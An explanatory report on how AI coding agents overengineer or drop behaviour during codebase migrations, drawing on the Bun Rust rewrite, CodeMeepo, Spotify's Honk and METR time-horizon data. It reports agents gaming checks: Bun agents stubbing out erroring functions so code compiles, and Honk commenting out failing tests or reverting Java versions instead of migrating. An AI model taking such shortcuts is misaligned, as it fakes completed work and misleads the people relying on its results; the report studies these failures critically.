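# Overengineering and missed details when coding agents migrate large codebases

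## What a codebase migration is and how it can fail

A codebase is all the files behind a piece of software: the program text, its settings, and the scripts that turn them into something a computer can run. Codebase migration means moving a working system to a different programming language, framework, platform or build tool while keeping its behaviour. According to *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 trial migrations for AI systems, teams migrate when they no longer want to maintain the technology under an old system, and the work is still expensive and mostly manual.

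AI coding agents can now attempt a whole migration with little human help, but two faults recur in their work. They sometimes add code or structure that nobody needed, which programmers call overengineering. They also sometimes lose something the old system did, often something small, which this report calls a missed detail.

### What a system rests on

Most programs need code from elsewhere to work. Each such piece of code is a dependency, and a typical system has dozens. A framework is a dependency that the programmer arranges the whole application around. For example, Flask is a Python framework for writing web services, which are programs that answer requests sent over the internet. The programmer writes only the code that produces each answer. Flask reads the incoming request, finds and runs the right piece of that code, and packages the result as a response. The language, framework,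 platform (the operating system or other host on which the program runs) and build tools together make up the stack.

Most serious codebases also include a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the software on known inputs and compare the results with expected answers. Programmers call a passing test green and a failing one red.

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges the task finished. Anthropic's guide *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into three phases: gather context, take action, and verify results. In a migration, one turn of the loop might involve searching the old files for every use of a framework, rewriting one of those uses, and running the tests. The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, does everything else. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes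 the harness as a scaffold that manages context, tools, prompts, state and control flow. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses.

The context window is the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once. Instructions, source files and the output of every command take up room in it. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, it fills fast, and performance degrades as it fills. One of the trial migrations in SWE Refactor Bench involves SQLite, a database with about 358,000 lines of source code. An agent has to work through a codebase of that size in pieces, and the first pieces may no longer be in the context window by the time it reaches the last.

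### Four kinds of migration

Hong and colleagues sort migrations by which part of the stack changes. In a language migration, the program is rewritten in another programming language. One of their tasks is to rewrite cmark, a C library that processes the text format Markdown, in Rust. Programs that already use cmark must be able to call the new version in the same way.

A framework migration keeps the language but changes the framework, for example by moving a Python web service from Flask to Starlette. *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri et al., 2026) studies such migrations in the large Java applications that businesses run.

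A platform migration changes the environment in which software runs. One task moves SQLite from POSIX, the standard set of services that Unix-like operating systems provide, to WASI, a closed-off environment in which a program gets only what the host explicitly grants. Moving a project from one operating system to another, the subject of *OS-Bench* (2026), is also a platform migration.

The fourth kind of migration replaces the build tool, the software that turns source files into a finished package. For example, Google's Java library Gson moves from Maven to Gradle. The source code hardly changes, but the package can still be missing a file or have a blank description, so a check has to examine the package as well as how the program runs.

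Each task in SWE Refactor Bench changes exactly one of the four. Real projects often change several at once. For example, a company that replaces a Java framework with a Python one changes its language and framework, and almost certainly its build tool.

### Why a migration is not a large bug fix

Benchmarks for coding agents developed around bug fixes, which are easy to check. At least one test fails because of the bug. After the agent changes the code, that test passes, which is the evidence that the agent did the work.

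Passing tests are not evidence that an agent has completed a migration. The old system works, so every test passes before the agent changes any code, and every test still passes after a perfect migration.

In Hong and colleagues' notation, $R_A$ is the original codebase and $R_S$ is the one the agent submits. $O(R)$ is everything an outsider can observe of the software that $R$ produces, such as what it prints, how it answers a web request and which files it installs. A test suite $T$ is a finite selection of those observations, and $rate(R; T)$ is the share of its tests that $R$ passes. The expected answers come from $R_A$, so $rate(R_A; T) = 1$ for any $T$. An agent that does nothing submits $R_S = R_A$ and therefore scores 100%, however many tests are added.

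Success therefore takes two conditions. Write $Σ_A$ for the old stack and $Σ_B$ for the new one.

- The migration condition: $Σ_B$ builds the delivered software, and $Σ_A$ is absent from the codebase and from everything that the build pulls in.
- The preservation condition: $O(R_S) = O(R_A)$. From outside, the migrated system behaves exactly as the original did.

Neither condition implies the other. The untouched codebase fully meets the preservation condition but not the migration condition, while an empty Starlette project does the reverse. Checking the migration condition requires a person or a model to read the code. Checking the preservation condition requires running both systems. A test suite can disprove preservation with a single failure but can't prove it, because passing tests only show that it holds for the cases somebody thought to include.

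Whether all the tests pass at the start depends on where they run. *OS-Bench* gives the agent a codebase developed on one operating system and instructs it to fix all compatibility problems until the regression tests pass on another. Presumably some of those tests fail there at first. If so, the agent can see them go from failing to passing as it works. This shows that the program now runs on the new system, but not how much code specific to the old one remains.

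### Requirements that nobody wrote down

New software needs a specification, a statement of what the program should do. In a migration, the original program can serve this purpose because it can be run and inspected, which also makes exact testing possible. But somebody still has to think of inspecting the right things.

This is difficult in a framework migration. Hong and colleagues point out that most of what the migration has to reproduce is work the old framework did for the application, which leaves no trace in the application's own code. Their examples are the form of error messages, the conversion of parameters (such as whether the text "7" in a web address counts as the number 7), and the choice of response format when a client accepts several.

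A redirect, for example, sends the browser to another address with a numeric code that determines how it makes the next request. Flask's documentation gives 303 as the default code, and 302 before version 3.2. Starlette's *Responses* page gives 307. After a 303, the browser fetches the new address as an ordinary page, but after a 307 it repeats the original request there, so a customer who has just sent an order form sends it again. If the programmer relied on the default, the code doesn't appear in the application, so an agent could translate every line faithfully between the two frameworks and still change whether the order is resent.

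Some differences between frameworks raise an error in testing, so they are less likely to reach users than differences that raise none. For example, Flask converts Python's exact decimal numbers, which are often used for prices, into text before sending them. Starlette's default response uses Python's standard function for this job, which raises an error unless it is given a conversion, and Starlette doesn't give it one. After a migration from Flask to Starlette, the first test that sends a price in this format will crash, and the agent will see why.

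### One small service, migrated badly in two ways

Suppose a library runs a Flask service that returns a member's record. The data travels as JSON, a text format in which each value follows a name, or key. The programmer wrote one line, `return jsonify(name="Zoë", id=7)`, and Flask sends this:

```
{"id":7,"name":"Zo\u00eb"}
```

An agent moves the service to Starlette and replaces `jsonify` with `JSONResponse`, its obvious counterpart, keeping the name and the id in the order in which the programmer wrote them. Starlette sends this:

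```
{"name":"Zoë","id":7}
```

The documentation confirms that the defaults produce this output. Flask sorts the keys and replaces accented letters with escape codes by default, though the programmer can turn either setting off. Starlette does neither. FastAPI is built on Starlette, and its reference page *Custom Response Classes* reprints the relevant source code, in which `JSONResponse` passes the data to Python's standard JSON function with the escape codes turned off and does not request sorting. Python's *json* documentation shows that sorting is off by default, so the keys stay in their original order. Flask also adds a line break after the JSON, which Starlette does not. The line break isn't visible above, but *The Flask Response Object* shows it in an extract from Flask's code.

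Any program that parses the JSON gets the same record from either version, so an ordinary test that checks that the id is 7 still passes. But if a partner library stores a fingerprint of each raw response and uses it to detect changes to members, it will treat every member as changed after the migration.

That is a missed detail, a requirement stated or implied by the old system's behaviour that the migrated system fails to meet. The preservation condition has no exception for clients who rely on the wrong thing. The partner is arguably at fault, since the order of keys in JSON carries no meaning and nobody promised to keep it, although Flask's documentation recommends sorted keys as something that "may be useful for some caching situations", which is roughly how the partner uses them. The library may well decide that the old key order is not worth keeping, but somebody should make that decision,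 and in this migration nobody knew it was needed.

The repair is small. Starlette's documentation recommends a subclass, a variant of an existing component that changes one part of it:

```python
class SortedJSONResponse(JSONResponse):
    def render(self, content):
        text = json.dumps(content, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
        return (text + "\n").encode("utf-8")
```

These four lines restore the sorted keys, the escape codes and the line break for records made of text and ordinary numbers. An agent that noticed and fixed only the key order would still break the partner's fingerprints.

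Now suppose that the agent gets all of this right and then keeps going:

```python
class ResponseFactory(ABC):
    @abstractmethod
    def create(self, content): ...

class SortedJSONResponseFactory(ResponseFactory):
    def create(self, content):
        return SortedJSONResponse(content)
```

The first class is an interface, a general description of anything that can make a response. The second is its only implementation, and it just calls the class that already solved the problem. An interface is useful when the program has to choose between several implementations, but nobody has asked for a second one here. This is overengineering, which means adding code, abstraction or options that the task did not need. Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, guidance for its model Claude Opus 4.5, similarly instructs the model to make only changes that the user requested or that are clearly necessary,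 and to leave out extra configurability and handling of situations that cannot arise.

The factory violates neither condition, because Flask is gone and the responses are identical to the old ones. Comparing the old and new behaviour will therefore never reveal the surplus code. It causes no trouble until the next programmer has to read through two extra classes to learn where a line of JSON comes from.

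Removing code to see whether anything breaks identifies surplus code only if the check covers everything that depends on it. The partner's fingerprints still match without the factory but not without `SortedJSONResponse`. If every test in the suite parses the JSON, though, the suite passes whichever piece is removed, and the four lines the partner needs look as superfluous as the factory to someone who doesn't know about the partner.

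Advice against one failure can also encourage the other. The same Anthropic guidance tells the model to trust framework guarantees. That is sensible for a small feature in a settled codebase but risky when the framework has just changed. Starlette's documentation advises that "you probably want to stick with JSONResponse by default". An agent that followed both would write the short, clean version that breaks the partner's fingerprints.

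Extra structure also doesn't protect against lost behaviour. The factory could just as easily have wrapped the plain `JSONResponse`, and then the library would have two more classes to maintain and the partner's fingerprints would still be wrong. The example is invented, but its frameworks match those in a SWE Refactor Bench task that moves httpbin, a real web service, from Flask to Starlette. Of 26 attempts by coding agents, 24 replaced Flask, and none of those 24 passed every check of the service's behaviour.

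## How agents carry out a long migration

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Claude Code depends on it, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Zig version had 1,448 files and 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work step by step. Jarred Sumner created Bun and directed the agents himself. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so his post is partly an advertisement for his employer's product. It is still useful evidence because he describes the false starts and admits to 19 faults that the rewrite introduced.

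Bun moved from Zig to Rust because it kept having two kinds of memory bug. A program has to free each piece of memory when it has finished with it, and Zig programmers write that step themselves. If they forget it, the program leaks memory, and if the program frees the same memory twice, it can crash. Rust frees memory automatically. Its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, also rejects code that would use memory after freeing it, except in blocks that the programmer has marked as unsafe.

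### Porting everything at once

Sumner's first decision was to rewrite Bun all at once rather than piece by piece. In a gradual rewrite, old and new code have to work side by side, which requires temporary code that somebody must later remember to delete. He had also ported a large program by hand before and found it better to do everything at once.

He also asked for Rust that looked machine-translated from the Zig, with improvements left for later. Programmers disagree about the merits of such a line-by-line port. It gives an agent few chances to overengineer, because the original already contains the design decisions, and it lets the maintainers recognise their own code. But lines that look the same in two languages can do different things, so an agent that copies the original too literally can fail to preserve its behaviour.

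If an agent ports everything at once, no test can run until almost the whole program exists, so a mistake can spread through hundreds of files before anything fails.

### A porting guide and a trial on three files

Before any agent wrote Rust, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude wrote the conclusions into a porting guide. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives its length as 600 lines and quotes some of the rules. One keeps out unneeded dependencies by banning several popular Rust libraries, because Bun has its own code for files and network connections. Another requires a comment wherever Rust's memory rules force an agent to rearrange the original code, which marks where details are most likely to be lost.

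Rust code must also make clear how long each piece of data stays valid, called its lifetime. Zig code doesn't specify lifetimes, so a group of agents read every data structure in Bun, traced how the program used each field and proposed a lifetime for it. Other agents reviewed the proposals, and the results went into a table for the translating agents to consult. An error in the guide or the table could do more damage than an error in any single file, because every agent that met the wrongly described pattern would repeat the mistake.

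Sumner then tried the process on three files. One agent translated each file, two others checked that the result behaved like the Zig original and followed the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections. This is adversarial review, in which a second agent with its own context window has instructions to find faults in a change. Sumner reasons that an author, human or model, is biased towards getting its own work accepted. He used the same arrangement in nearly every later stage, in about 50 automated loops that he calls workflows.

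Faulty code could look plausible. In one bug that the reviewers found, a function passed a connection to another library to close. The library closes connections slightly later, but Rust freed the connection's memory as soon as the function finished with it, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled, and the fix was a few words long.

In that case the reviewing agent saw only the changed lines, which kept the author's reasoning from influencing it. Those lines contained everything it needed to find the bug. But changed lines alone would not show that the original code had done something extra, so it matters that the reviewers of the first translation also compared each Rust file with its Zig source.

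### Sixty-four agents in one codebase

The next problem appeared about two minutes into the full run and could not have shown up in the three-file trial. Many agents were working in the same folder. Git, the tool programmers use to record changes, has one command that sets aside all unfinished changes in a folder and another that discards them. When an agent ran either command, it removed the other agents' work along with its own.

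Giving every agent its own copy of the codebase would have filled the disk, so Sumner instead had Claude change the instructions so that agents could only record specific files. He later divided the work among four copies, with 16 agents each. Details are easily lost when agents overwrite work. If a command discarded a reviewer's correction to one function, the faulty version might still compile, whereas a missing file would later stop the program from compiling.

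The new instructions also banned slow commands, including the Rust compiler. At peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and two reviewing agents read every line, but no one had run the code yet. This stage took about two days by Gergely's estimate, and none of the code worked at the end of it.

### Compiler errors and empty functions

The Zig compiler had treated Bun as a single unit. Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 units, called crates, so that it would compile faster. Crates can't depend on each other in a circle, and parts of Bun did, so the agents first had to decide where this code should go and then move it. After they moved it, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

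An automated loop ran the compiler on one crate at a time and saved the errors to a file, grouped by the source file they came from. The 64 agents then worked through the errors in teams of four, with one agent fixing, two reviewing and one applying the corrections. They finished in about 12 hours, mostly overnight.

To make every crate compile, some agents replaced the contents of functions that had errors with stubs, which are empty stand-ins with the right name. This removed the errors but also the functions' behaviour. Agents also began writing long comments to justify workarounds, a sign of the opposite fault, which is writing code that should not exist. Sumner added a rule that reviewers must send back any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He reports that both habits stopped within a few hours.

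### Getting the tests to pass

The program now compiled but crashed as soon as it started. Agents first got individual commands working, then ran Bun's own tests, about 100 files at a time. The usual team of four worked on each failure. Some of the tests deliberately use up network connections or start 10,000 processes, and the machine crashed several times.

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun runs whatever language Bun itself is written in, so the same tests worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. Willison (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, calls this a crucial enabling factor. It gave the project a fixed test suite, one that existed before the migration and ran unchanged on the result. If the agents had also had to port the tests, they could have carried the same misunderstanding into the program and its test, and the test would have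 passed.

In the last stage, the whole test suite ran on six combinations of operating system and processor. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Linux passed every test a day and a half later, and Windows was the last to pass, though platforms that had passed kept failing in later runs. On 14 May every test passed on all six, and Sumner merged the new code into the official codebase. The suite has 60,624 tests on Linux and makes almost 1.4 million checks. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running.

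Before the merge, agents also went through the port to remove duplicated code and reduce the number of unsafe blocks. Some of the duplication may have come from the Zig original.

### The person in charge and the bill

The merged change added just over a million lines, which is more than anyone can review properly in 11 days. Sumner spent most of his time reading what the workflows produced. When he saw a recurring fault, he changed the instructions that had led to it and let the agents fix the individual lines. He also compared many of the Zig and Rust files side by side and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching the differences. He ran some commands himself before merging.

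The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, not counting Sumner's own time or the cost of writing the tests. Gergely points out that Anthropic paid less than that because it sells access to its models at a margin. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and says Bun would never have spent that year. Gergely thinks other companies could repeat the process if they have a motivated engineer who knows the system well, a very thorough test suite, and the money to spend before they know whether it will work. Many old systems don't have such a thorough test suite.

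### Nineteen regressions

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) that the rewrite had introduced, about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig. Bun's developers had fixed them all. He explains four, each of which had got past the reviewing agents and the full test suite.

The first comes from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Simplified, it is:

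```
// Zig
assert(graph.insertStale(file) == index);

// Rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == index);
```

The line adds a file to a list and checks that it is in the right place. Zig always runs the part in brackets, but Rust deletes the entire line from the release build, the optimised version that users receive. The file was therefore never added to the list, and a feature that updates a web page while its developer edits the code sometimes broke. It still worked in the debug build, which programmers use for testing.

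The second regression involved text stored in two-byte units. When a byte was left over at the end, the Zig code ignored it, but the Rust function that replaced that code crashed. In the third, the program printed a stray letter after package names because the Rust code processed colour codes after inserting the name, while the Zig code had processed them before inserting it.

The fourth is a placeholder that the agents never replaced. Bun keeps long filenames in blocks of memory, and in the Zig version each block had room for 2,048. An agent wrote 64 in the Rust version, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. This cut the limit from about 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Those projects then triggered an old error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. On Mac and Linux, Bun's Zig builds left out the safety check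 that catches this error, so they would have written past the end of a list instead of stopping, but the Rust version crashed.

All four are missed details. Nobody writes down details like the odd byte or the order of the colour codes as requirements, but somebody could have found the placeholder by searching the new code for unfinished work.

Nineteen is a minimum, because most users could only get the Rust version as a preview when Sumner published the figure, although Claude Code had been using it since 17 June. The new version fixed 128 bugs that the last Zig version still had, and people use Bun to run programs in production, so on balance the rewrite looks like a success. But the test suite missed some behaviour that users then had to discover, even though it has more than a million checks.

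### CodeMeepo: fixed rules in place of a supervisor

Sumner decided when each stage of the Bun rewrite was finished. *CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a conventional program with fixed rules makes most of those decisions. The system has eight kinds of agent, which communicate only by passing files. The program reads the files and starts the next agent, so an agent can't end the migration just by reporting that it has finished.

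| Role | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzer | The old code, its tests and a brief | A list of behaviours and a design for the new system |
| Scoper | The list of behaviours, and later any gaps | An ordered series of milestones, each with its tests |
| Planner | The design and the milestones | A detailed plan and a skeleton of empty functions |
| Translator | One milestone, or a report of failures | Working code and small tests of its parts |
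| Validator | The new code and the tests | Counts of passes and failures, likely causes and hints for repair |
| Parity agent | The old and new code | A list of missing, empty or partial components |
| Benchmarker | The finished translation | Measurements of its speed and use of resources |
| Optimizer | The measurements and a history of earlier changes | One small set of changes, with reasons |

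A fixed test suite decides whether a milestone is complete. The Translator never sees it and receives only the Validator's report, which makes it harder to write code that satisfies the tests and nothing else. If milestone $j$ adds the tests $τ_j$, then milestone $k$ has to pass

$$G_k = τ_0 \cup τ_1 \cup \dots \cup τ_k$$

so later work can't break earlier work without a test failing, at least where a test exists. In the published experiments the Translator had six attempts at a milestone. After that the program postponed the failing tests and moved on, and it tried them once more near the end. The postponed tests stay on record, which is a sensible defence against forgotten placeholders like Bun's.

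The Parity agent looks for details that no test covers. It compares the two codebases component by component, and each gap it reports becomes a new milestone. The largest trial moved xcvrd, a 15,554-line program that manages the optical modules connecting network switches, from Python to Rust. There, the Parity agent found four behaviours that the translation lacked and no test exercised, so a migration that stopped when its tests passed would have lost them. They included a short wait after somebody plugs in a module and the program's command-line options.

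Habibi and colleagues tried CodeMeepo on nine programs, using Claude Sonnet 5 for every agent. It passed 1,334 of 1,348 tests, while ReCodeAgent, an earlier multi-agent system running on the same model, passed 1,129. The difference in pass rate was much larger on xcvrd, where CodeMeepo passed all 105 tests, ReCodeAgent passed 53 and a single agent passed 27. Five rounds of optimisation then improved five of xcvrd's ten benchmarks, by 25% on average, and the final version still passed every test.

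The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers built their own version of ReCodeAgent and wrote the xcvrd tests themselves. The competing systems could also run the tests, but most had no procedure for acting on the results, so part of CodeMeepo's lead probably comes from using the tests more systematically. xcvrd is also much smaller than Bun, at about 3% of its size.

CodeMeepo also has no equivalent check for surplus code. The Parity agent checks whether each old component has a counterpart in the new system, but not whether each new component is needed. The Planner even adds some structure only so that tests can substitute fake parts for real ones. The original program didn't need this structure. It may be worthwhile, but if it isn't, none of CodeMeepo's conditions for success would lead to its removal.

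### Replacing a system piece by piece

GitHub took the gradual route that Sumner had rejected. In 2026, it moved its Copilot runtime, the program that runs its coding agents, from TypeScript to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) puts the result at 800,000 lines. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they join the codebase.

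Each pull request replaced one component. The remaining TypeScript called the new Rust through the N-API interface, so the half-converted program kept working, and GitHub shipped 135 releases during the migration. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the company reported large improvements in memory use and start-up time. Toub estimated that the work cost around $120,000 for the models and took about three weeks of his own time, where a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

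Toub drove most of the work, but he had a team behind him. News coverage made it a story about one engineer and $120,000, and *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) contrasts those headlines with the reality. Both people and automated tests checked the changes, which averaged more than 6,000 lines per pull request if the 128 pull requests contained all the new code.

In a gradual migration, a lost detail can show up in the next release, when only one component has changed, so the cause is easier to find. Surplus code is harder to avoid. Every boundary between old and new needs code to carry data across, and that code has no purpose once both sides are in Rust. Somebody then has to delete it, even though the program works just as well with it left in. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, accepted a similar trade-off when it moved another product's runtime from Python to Rust while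 customers were using it. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes that project.

Lovable, whose product builds websites with AI, moved 850,000 lines of its own site between two web frameworks over six months, one page address at a time and mostly with agents. Import React's *cursor ditched solid for react and blamed the agents* mentions one serious incident. The new site ran on a platform that allowed each process 128 megabytes of memory, and loading one data file exceeded that limit, causing half of all requests to fail for 11 minutes. An agent would have had trouble predicting this from the old and new code, because the limit appeared in neither.

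Cursor, which makes a code editor, gave a similar job to agents with much less supervision. It wanted to see whether they could move the editor's interface from a framework called Solid to a rival, React. In the system Cursor was testing at the time, planning agents divided up the work, worker agents did it, and a judging agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). According to Cursor, the migration ran for over three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. It passed the automated tests and early checks but still needed careful review.

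The new version was about 73,000 lines longer than the old one. Some of that could be overengineering, some could be old code the agents hadn't yet removed, and some might be unavoidable because React needs more code for the same job. The line totals don't show how much of the increase came from each.

Bytes' *Cursor dumps Solid, birthday ruined* reports that by August 2026 Cursor had almost finished moving from Solid to React, and that Lauren Tan, one of its engineers, confirmed the switch. It is unclear whether the agents' experimental version was the one that shipped. Cursor switched partly because coding agents wrote poor Solid code. Solid looks like React but behaves differently, and Import React reports that the resemblance confused the agents. Bun's regressions had a similar cause, in that the code looked right because it resembled something else.

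It's unclear from these projects whether migrating all at once is safer than migrating gradually, because they differ in size, languages and test quality. The traditional objection to migrating all at once was that a company had to stop improving its product for a year or more, but Bun's pause lasted 11 days. A company with a test suite like Bun's can now reasonably avoid the temporary code that a gradual migration needs. Without such a test suite, it would be hard to justify replacing the whole system in a single step, because users would run into all the lost details on the same day.

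### One small change in thousands of places

Many migrations require a small change to each of many programs. A company may need to move thousands of programs to a newer version of Java, for example. Spotify has long used scripts for this, and its *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports more than 2.5 million automated changes, most of which were merged without human review. A script makes exactly the same edit everywhere. According to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), that worked for about 70% of Spotify's programs and failed on the rest because they were unusual in some way.

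Airbnb saw the same pattern when it moved 3,500 test files to a new testing library. Gergely reports in *We need to talk about migrations with AI* that a language model converted 75% of the files in four hours. Improving the process and running it for four more days raised the total to 97%, and engineers needed another week for the remaining 3%.

Spotify built a coding agent called Honk for the unusual cases. Each job is small enough to avoid most of the coordination problems that Bun had, and a mistake usually affects one program. But Honk may work without close supervision, and early versions took shortcuts. Some commented out failing tests so that they no longer ran. Others went back to an older version of Java instead of migrating. Honk now has to build and test its change on separate servers before it can open a pull request.

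Spotify also tried using a second model to compare each change with the original request and reject those that went beyond it. This model rejected about a quarter of Honk's sessions, and the agent then corrected itself in half of those cases, according to daily.dev's summary of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025). Spotify had removed the second model by March 2026. Its engineers said it had blocked valid changes, and that with better models, instructions to verify the work were enough. The rejection rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often Honk overreached, since it includes an unknown number of false alarms.

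Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) reports more than 1,500 merged pull requests by November 2025, and by the following March Honk was reaching 1,000 every ten days. These counts can't be converted into an acceptance rate without the number of pull requests that reviewers rejected.

Meta's system, RACER, works much like a migration tool, but it improves existing code without moving it to a new stack. It searches the company's code for problems such as unused functions, writes a change for each and sends it to an engineer. Mockus, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale*, found that 35% of the RACER changes merged into the codebase had no human edits. This figure also excludes changes that engineers rejected.

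The same study measured how much working time the accepted changes took. Changes that nobody edited took 4% as much time as an ordinary change written by hand, and changes that engineers edited took 34%. Similar clean-up work done by hand is a fairer baseline, and it took 76%. The savings are large against either baseline, but they apply to tasks that RACER had selected itself and engineers had accepted.

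Mockus and colleagues also measured the time needed for later changes to the same files, which needless complexity should increase. It fell slightly more in files cleaned up by RACER than in files cleaned up by people, though the researchers acknowledge that RACER may have picked easier files. They also report that some of RACER's changes grew too broad, and that engineers couldn't keep up with the number of changes to review. Spotify had the same review backlog and responded in part by letting the engineers running a migration approve their own pull requests.

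## How reliability falls as software tasks get longer

Companies mostly write about migrations that worked, so the projects above can't show how often agents fail at long jobs. Controlled tests can show this to a limited extent. The best known come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures how much work AI agents can do without help. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

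METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Like those tasks, a migration has results that a program can check, but it is often far longer and depends on a codebase with years of history. A time horizon measured on these tasks is therefore only a rough guide to how an agent would perform on a migration.

### How METR measures a time horizon

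METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one slow person. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

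An agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and people check the suspicious ones for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results, which Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes as

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half for any value of $\beta$.

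The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent will run. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR's professionals come to each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer. If a system's own developers could migrate a component in a day and a newcomer would need a week, the job counts as a week on METR's scale.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters to anyone who plans to rerun a failed migration until it works. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would solve about 98% of tasks, but GPT-5 left about a third of these tasks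 unsolved after six attempts.

### The November 2026 figures

In METR's latest results, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. The horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimate, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), was a doubling every 196 days since 2019, so progress has sped up considerably.

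METR needed new tasks because the old ones were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the previous set took people 16 hours or more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had often guessed how long the longest tasks would take people. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

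The trend is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

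### A constant chance of failure

A company that hands over a migration will want better odds than one in two. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple way to estimate them. Suppose a task is a chain of small steps, the agent has to get every step right, and its chance of failing is the same in each hour of human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the time horizon as its half-life:

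$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. With $h = 27$, an agent completes half of 27-hour tasks and a quarter of 54-hour tasks. For an 8-hour task the chance is $2^{-8/27}$, or about 81%. Solving for the length that gives a chosen success rate $p$ yields

$$t = h \log_2(1/p)$$

so an agent with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes.

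METR also publishes 80% horizons for some models, which can be used to test this formula. Ord's model predicts that the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. For six models released between November 2025 and April 2026, it was roughly four to ten times as long, according to figures Metavert took from METR's data file. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had the longest horizons of the six, at 17.4 hours for 50% and 3.1 hours for 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of 70 minutes.

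The table compares the two curves for a model with a 27-hour horizon. METR's curve here uses a $\beta$ of about 0.8, derived from the two Mythos Preview figures. Newer models may have a different slope.

| | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, $\beta ≈ 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Success on an 8-hour task | 81% | 73% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 36% | 42% |
| Longest task at 80% success | 8.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
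| Longest task at 90% success | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 23 minutes | 5 minutes |

METR's curve predicts lower success rates on short tasks and higher ones on long tasks. Nobody has measured the values in the bottom row. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on whether any of them were broken. One broken task in a hundred would keep a perfect agent from scoring above 99%.

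### What happens when an agent can repair its mistakes

Ord's formula gives implausibly low odds of success for the largest migrations. Agents finished the Bun rewrite, which Sumner thought would have taken three engineers a year, or about 6,000 hours of work. For a 27-hour horizon, the formula puts the chance of success at $2^{-222}$, or less than one in $10^{66}$.

The formula counts a task as failed after one mistake, but most mistakes in software can be fixed. Bun's agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then hundreds of failing test files. Even without a person directing it, an agent can run its code, read the error and try again. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes much of the growth in horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes.

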